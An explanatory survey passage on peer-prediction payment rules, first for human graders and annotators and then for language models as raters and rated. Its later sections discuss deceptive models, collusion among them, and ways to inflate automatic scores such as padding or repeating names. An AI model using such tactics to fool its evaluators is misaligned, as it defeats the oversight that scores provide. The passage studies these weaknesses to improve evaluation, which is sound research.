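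Once the payer knows which essays look good at a glance, he can measure agreement separately for those essays and the rest, just as he can for essays from two different schools. In the example, honest graders then still earn 30 cents, and those who go by length earn nothing.

This works only for a cue that the graders reveal. Graders could predict that careless graders will go by length, while basing their own verdicts on whether the title has an odd number of letters. Their verdicts would agree perfectly among both long and short essays, so conditioning on length wouldn't remove the reward.

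### Good work and good pay

Even if every grader is honest, a truthful rule may pay a bad grader more than a good one. Its guarantee covers expected payments, but a student who graded carefully and got a bad mark for it will care about the payment she actually received. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B. They call how reliably a rule's payments reflect the quality of each person's reports its "measurement integrity". One measure of it is the correlation between payments and quality.

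A mechanism with a strong guarantee of truthfulness can still make large random errors in its payments, and it may require more data than a class can supply. In Burrell and Schoenebeck's simulations, students mark four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. Kong's determinant rule needs at least 22 items when there are 11 possible marks, so it pays everyone zero. Burrell and Schoenebeck had to modify the setting to test the rule, and it still didn't do particularly well. The correlated agreement mechanism has a milder version of the same problem, because it must learn which of 121 pairs of marks tend to occur together.

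The simulations used classes of 500 students with 1 to 15 assignments, and covered 50 semesters for each number of assignments. Students differed in how hard they worked and in whether they marked too high or too low, but all reported honestly. The measure of a mark's quality was its squared distance from the true grade.

A very simple rule and a statistical refinement of it did best. The simple rule deducts the squared distance between a student's mark and the average mark for the submission. With enough assignments, its payments correlated almost perfectly with the quality of the marks. Most peer-prediction rules did worse than even paying for exact matches. The main exceptions were two versions of Schoenebeck and Yu's rule that used a statistical model of each student's bias and reliability, which required estimating far fewer numbers than a full table of marks would.

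The same rules performed best when Burrell and Schoenebeck applied them to real grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University, though the results were much noisier. The data covered four semesters and about 10,900 peer grades.

The simple rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose the class average is 7 and a student thinks a submission deserves a 3. The other graders' marks will probably be closer to 7 than hers, so she can reduce her expected deduction by reporting a 5. In simulated classes of 100, Burrell and Schoenebeck had one honest student switch to this strategy or one of five others, and recorded how her rank changed. Hedging towards the average raised her rank under the simple rule. Under the version of Schoenebeck and Yu's rule based on Shannon information and the statistical model, almost no switch raised it on average. That rule had one of the best balances between fairness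 and resistance to manipulation, although a student might find a strategy outside these six that raises her rank more.

### Converting a rule into checked items

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) converts the correlation between pay and quality into the share of items a payer would have to check to motivate graders equally well. The conversion helps because a payer can't judge from a correlation of, say, 0.5 whether a rule is worth using. A rule with an equivalence of 1 is as good as checking every item, and a rule with an equivalence of 0 is no better than checking none.

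Suppose several equally accurate graders each mark 100 essays as pass or fail, and each grader's score is the share she got right among the essays the payer checks. The correlation between this score and her accuracy on all 100 essays is the square root of the share checked, so checking 25 essays gives a correlation of 0.5. A peer-prediction rule whose scores have the same correlation with accuracy therefore has a spot check equivalence of 0.25.

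Suppose a grader's score is the number of times she matches a colleague. If both are right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the score's correlation with her accuracy is 0.62, which makes it as informative as checking 39 essays. If both are right only 70% of the time, it is as informative as checking 14.

Xu and colleagues also calculate equivalence from sensitivity, which is how much a grader's average score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Sensitivity gives the same result as the correlation in this example, and they prove that the two methods sometimes agree exactly.

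The correlation also determines how much the payer must spend. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, two graders compete for a prize, and each grader's cost is the square of her effort. To get one unit of effort from each, the payer needs a prize of about 7.09 if the scores measure quality perfectly and 14.18 if the correlation is 0.5. In the pass-or-fail example, checking a quarter of the essays instead of all would therefore double the prize needed.

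Xu and colleagues use this framework to answer the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They cite a study by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which peer prediction was about as sensitive to effort as checking 20% of the tasks, provided graders already worked reasonably hard. In their model, unlike Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's, the payer cares about the total payment and graders can choose any level of effort.

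Spot check equivalence also assumes that graders report what they see. In the example above, paying for matches is equivalent to checking 39 essays, but two graders can still earn the maximum by calling everything good. The measure can therefore help a payer choose between payment rules if he has another reason to expect honest reports, but it doesn't answer the objection about cues that take little effort to observe.

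### Annotators who compare two answers

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on such preference data for its Llama 2 model. The usual peer prediction rules for many similar items don't fit these judgements, because the answer to one comparison helps predict the answer to another. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

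Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment on this connection. Suppose Ann compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cara compares C and A. Ann receives a bonus if the other two comparisons together support hers and pays a penalty if they contradict it:

| Ben's and Cara's reports | If Ann prefers A | If Ann prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| C is better than B, and A is better than C | +2 | −2 |
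| B is better than C, and C is better than A | −2 | +2 |
| C is better than both | 0 | 0 |
| C is worse than both | 0 | 0 |

Write each report as 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer in her pair and −1 if she prefers the second. Ann's payment is then her report times Ben's, minus her report times Cara's. The payer can add 2 to every payment so that nobody loses money. (Chen, Feng and Yu suggest adding 1, which would still leave some payments at −1.)

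The condition on the comparisons is called strong stochastic transitivity. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. Ann must also think each answer is equally likely to win before she looks at them, and it must not matter which annotator gets which pair.

1. If Ann finds A better than B, this is evidence that A is strong and B is weak.
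2. She should then expect C to have a better chance against B than against A.
3. Ben is therefore more likely than Cara to prefer C, so an honest report from Ann matches Ben's more often than Cara's. If she finds B better, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

Chen, Feng and Yu call this property uniform dominance. For example, suppose that all six rankings of the three answers are equally likely, and that people choose correctly between neighbours in the ranking 70% of the time and between the best and the worst 90% of the time. If Ann reports honestly, her report matches Ben's with probability 0.58 and Cara's with probability 0.42. On average, she earns 0.32 by being honest and loses 0.32 by reporting the opposite.

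If everyone always prefers the first answer, or chooses at random, the bonus and the penalty cancel on average. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. As usual, annotators earn the same if they all reverse every comparison. Each annotator needs to make only one comparison, and the payer doesn't need to estimate how often people agree. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that this is the only payment that makes honesty strictly optimal whenever uniform dominance holds, up to rescaling it or adding amounts that depend only on Ben's and Cara's reports.

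Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payment on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. For each person, they averaged the payment over 100 random draws of three kinds of sushi and two other people. More than 75% of the people had a positive average when everyone's reports matched their rankings, compared with about half when all the reports were random. They had chosen women of similar age and background, partly to avoid serious violations of transitivity, but they say the payment also worked in more varied groups.

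The same formula can use friendships instead of comparisons, with a bonus for agreeing with a friend and a penalty for agreeing with a non-friend. Chen, Feng and Yu used data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm to calculate payments for reporting whether one listens to Lady Gaga. Honest reports would have earned 0.37 on average, and random ones almost nothing. Nobody in either dataset received these payments, so the results show that people's opinions have roughly the right pattern, but not how people would report if they were paid.

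Chen, Feng and Yu expect the method to work better for judgements of quality than for political opinions, on which people may be divided. In the example with three answers, an annotator whose tastes were the opposite of everyone else's would lose 0.32 on average by reporting honestly.

The guarantee also doesn't cover annotators who all rely on a cue they can see without reading the answers. If they all choose the longer answer, their comparisons never contradict each other. With three answers of different lengths, C has the middle length a third of the time, and Ann then receives 2. She earns 0.67 on average, more than twice what she earns by reporting honestly in the example. The payer can prevent this by comparing only answers of similar length, but annotators could still agree to choose the one with more bullet points.

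## Language models as the raters and the rated

Companies train language models on annotators' comparisons, and they also train and test them with automatic scores. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many questions and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score plays the same role as a payment to an annotator, so a badly chosen score can reward guessing just as a badly chosen payment can reward careless grading.

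### A score for stated confidence

When the developer has an answer key, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so this reward creates no incentive to distinguish them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the reward. The reward becomes 2*q* − *q*² if the answer is correct and −*q*² if it is wrong.

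Othman and Sandholm proposed this score for a payer who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success. It also suits a language model, because the model's choice of answer likewise determines which probability the developer can check. The model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true confidence in it. If that confidence is *p*, its average score is *p*².

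The reward for correctness must be large enough that a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. If a correct answer earns *w* before the deduction, an honest model's expected reward is *p*² − (1 − *w*)*p*, which rises with *p* throughout the range from 0 to 1 only if *w* is at least 1. With a smaller *w*, an obviously wrong answer with zero stated confidence can earn more than a plausible one. The logarithmic score has this problem for every *w*. When *w* is 1 under that score, a model whose best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right has a higher expected reward if it gives one that is certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score works if correctness has enough weight.

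Their theorem describes the reward's maximum, which training may not reach. They tested it by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model could not always know the answer.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
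|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The second row shows what a model would score if it always claimed certainty. A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since a model could achieve it by stating 62% for every answer. Its average squared error would then be 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so its stated confidence separated them only modestly.

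*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the same reward and also uses the confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making up plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

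They propose telling the model a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the break-even confidence for several deductions:

| Points deducted for an error | Break-even confidence | Expected score at 60% confidence |
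|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

A single test of this kind shows only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. But a tester who varies the threshold can reward exact confidence without asking for a number. Suppose he multiplies all the points by 1 − *t*, so that a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that answers whenever the threshold is below *q* averages *q* − *q*²/2 when its answer is right and −*q*²/2 when it is wrong. These averages are half the rewards that Damani and colleagues use.

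Such tests provably reward guessing, and the proof is very short. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests also cause models to make things up, but they didn't check this by training models under different kinds of grading and comparing them. The HotpotQA results offer some support for the claim, since training on correctness alone raised the calibration error on other tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. However, a test affects a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues reply that leaderboards do guide developers, which is why they want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding another test for made-up answers.

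### How much one text reveals about another

A review of a scientific paper has no answer key. Two reviewers' texts may still share information, but the payer can't estimate it by counting, because the same text almost never occurs twice. A language model can supply the probabilities instead. It gives a probability for each successive piece of a text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole. The score of a review *x*, compared with another review *y* of the same paper, is

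ln Pr[*y* | *x*] − ln Pr[*y*].

If including one reviewer's text, *x*, in the prompt makes the other reviewer's text, *y*, five times as likely, *x* scores ln 5, or about 1.61. The average score over many papers is the Shannon mutual information between the two reviewers' texts, if the model's probabilities are right.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) calls this score GEM. Reviews are also easier to predict from each other when their styles are similar, so a language model first rewrites both in a uniform style. A second version, GEM-S, includes the reviewed paper's abstract in both predictions, so that repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score. This is like measuring agreement separately for essays from each school.

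They compared these scores with simply asking GPT-4o to judge each review. On about 180 student reviews of project proposals, the rank correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o. They then altered reviews of 300 conference papers and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
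| Deleting every other sentence | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Substituting a review based only on the abstract | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Having GPT-4o rephrase it | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Adding meaningless sentences | −0.07 | +0.11 |

GPT-4o agreed slightly better with the instructor, but its scores rose after changes that added nothing.

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues also used GEM to rank models as reviewers. Several large models scored above the average human, but when the predictions also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, humans scored highest. The ranking therefore depends on which information the evaluator discounts.

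### A critic that recognises pairs

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal information it has when its overseer can't check the answer. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) treats this as peer prediction. In its main method, a language model, called the critic, judges whether two responses seem to be about the same source. The score is the share of genuine pairs that get a yes from the critic, minus the share of mismatched pairs that do. If the critic answers yes for 90% of genuine pairs and 5% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.85.

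*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that this difference can't exceed the total-variation information (defined as half the sum of absolute differences), and that the best possible critic reaches that limit. For good-or-bad verdicts, a critic that outputs yes whenever two verdicts match gives Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. The critic extends their rule to texts by determining which pairs count as agreement.

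Robertson and Koyejo used ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses under 29 or 30 sets of instructions. Some asked for faithful work, sometimes in an unusual style, and others for distortion or minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini was also the critic. Good-faith responses outscored the others by an average of 5.2 standard deviations, with gaps from 1.8 for peer reviews to 7.2 for summaries of Reddit posts. An estimate of Shannon information from another model's probabilities gave an average gap of 1.9. A model asked directly which response was better, without seeing the source, preferred the bad peer reviews by 1.7 standard deviations. When it could see the source, it separated the groups by more than half a standard deviation in eight of nine datasets.

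A high score doesn't show that a response is true. On news summaries, the critic's score averaged 0.70 for faithful summaries, 0.64 for human ones and 0.62 for summaries written as conspiracy theories. A conspiracy theory can still score well because it reveals which news story it is about. The judge that saw the article gave faithful summaries 0.88, but it scored the conspiracy theories well above the human summaries, at 0.70 and 0.23, while the critic scored them slightly below.

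Robertson and Koyejo also made four surface changes to the Reddit summaries: flipping upper and lower case, imposing a uniform format, adding constant padding and inserting patterns taken from the context. On average, the gap between good and bad responses changed as follows:

| Method | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Critic | −21% |
| Shannon estimate | −82% |
| GPPM, an earlier score based on log-probabilities | −5% |
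| Judge that sees the source | −29% |
| Judge that doesn't see the source | −221% |

They conclude that their methods are 10 to 100 times as robust as judges. This figure depends heavily on the judge that isn't shown the source, whose gap reportedly changed by −2157% after the case was flipped. The percentage is so large because the gap started at only 0.05 standard deviations and fell to about −1. The critic has a modest advantage over the judge that is shown the source.

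Robertson and Koyejo prefer the critic to Shannon information partly because of a theorem they give. No method can reliably certify more than about 2 ln *N* nats of Shannon information, plus a constant, from *N* pairs of texts without assumptions about how the texts are distributed. Certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ pairs. This limit doesn't affect total-variation information, which can't exceed 1. They take the critic's smaller loss under tampering as confirmation. GPPM lost even less, which they call surprising, but GPPM isn't a measure of mutual information, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

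They also prove that *f*-mutual information is the only payment that resists garbling under their conditions. One condition is that the payment is an average over single pairs of reports, which excludes Kong's determinant rule.

### Weak models that score stronger ones

These experiments changed the text or the instructions but didn't train any model to raise its score. They show whether particular tricks work, but not whether a model would find a better one through training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) does train a model on a peer-prediction score.

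Qiu and colleagues adapt Schoenebeck and Yu's three roles. An expert model, with only 135 million parameters, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing another's, and the participant whose answer it saw earns the increase in log-probability. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher score. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, and worked better than training on the opinions of a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, the pairs were fixed in advance, so the model had little opportunity to discover new ways of raising the score.

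The expert's size matters in an unexpected way. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues correlated the scores of individual answers with whether they were correct:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

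They explain that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more. This would explain a correlation near zero with a strong expert, but not a negative one. They also point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be small, and that average scores by subject correlate at 0.50 with accuracy. That explains the size of the figures but not their sign. The correlation also varies by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to −0.56 in general knowledge.

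In tests with deceptive models, peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, while direct judges did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for current ones.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and the best-paid one, if the models share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem allows different beliefs if there are enough participants and experts. It requires at least

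(16*B*/ε) · ln(*B*/ε + *A*/δ)

of each, where *A* is the number of possible answers, ε the most a model might gain by deviating, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and *B* a bound on how much beliefs vary. Even if *B* is only 1, a question with four options needs about 720 participants and 720 experts for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The experiments used a handful of each. Their finding that larger groups detect deception better agrees with the direction of the theorem, but its guarantee doesn't cover them.

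The theorems also cover one model deviating alone but not collusion, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, an individual participant still usually gained by being honest.

They also accept that the theory alone predicts honesty only in models that are trained on the score or can work out how to maximise it. But in their experiments, training an ordinary model on the score changed its accuracy little, which suggests to them that the score can evaluate such models without training them on it first.

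### Mistakes that models share

Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and a mutual-information score counts these as shared information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In one case, two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

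Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and half the questions have the answer "yes". If the models' errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the questions, and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives each a score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If they always make the same errors, they agree on every question and score 0.50 without being any more accurate. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, scores only 0.27 when paired with one of them, so the rule ranks a copy above a more accurate model.

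The data processing inequality still holds here, but it applies equally to information about the question and information about other models. A model that could give the right answer may earn more by repeating a mistake it can predict its peers will make, just as graders can earn more by judging essays by their length.

An evaluator with an answer key can distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement on wrong ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and measures how often both models give the same wrong answer. The evaluator needs the key to identify those pairs.

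Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, their score might unfairly rank GPT-4o first, so the references need to include original human judgements. Qiu and colleagues tested whether honest answers score well merely because they resemble each other. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, and smaller experts still detected deception better. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but models from different families can still share mistakes.

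### Fooling the model that keeps score

The theorems concern the true mutual information, but the score is another model's estimate of it. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that if the average estimate is within ε of the true value for both honest and manipulated texts, no manipulation can raise the average score by more than 2ε. They call this a strong condition because the estimate must be accurate for every manipulation, including kinds that are new to the model.

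Accurate estimates on honest texts are enough to stop manipulation from raising GEM or the critic's score above what honesty would earn. The logarithmic score is proper, so using the wrong probabilities can only worsen GEM's average prediction of the reference, and the prediction made without the candidate's text is the same for everyone. The critic's score can't exceed the true information either. Under both scores, a manipulated text can therefore gain at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the honest one. If two honest summaries share 0.9 units of total-variation information and the critic detects only 0.6, manipulation could gain up to 0.3, for instance by repeating names that make the source easier to recognise.

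GEM has this protection only while the reference stays the same. If both texts contain the same meaningless padding, a language model predicts the padding much better after seeing one copy, and the score counts the improvement as shared information. The peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues has the same weakness when everyone says "good". In Robertson and Koyejo's test, constant padding raised the Shannon-based score by 20% and the critic's score by 3%.

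Xu, Lu and colleagues compared these methods on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, using six ways of removing information from a text and six ways of trying to inflate its score. Asking a model to judge the text directly agreed best with human ratings but was vulnerable to manipulation. The most robust method overall was a new version of the critic's score, which breaks the reference into separate statements and calculates the share that the candidate supports. It then subtracts the share of statements from an unrelated reference that the candidate supports. A review that supports six of ten statements in the matching reference and one of ten in the unrelated one scores 0.5. Vague remarks that would fit any paper tend to support statements in both references, so their effects on the score cancel. But if the reference contains a false statement, supporting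 it still raises the candidate's score.
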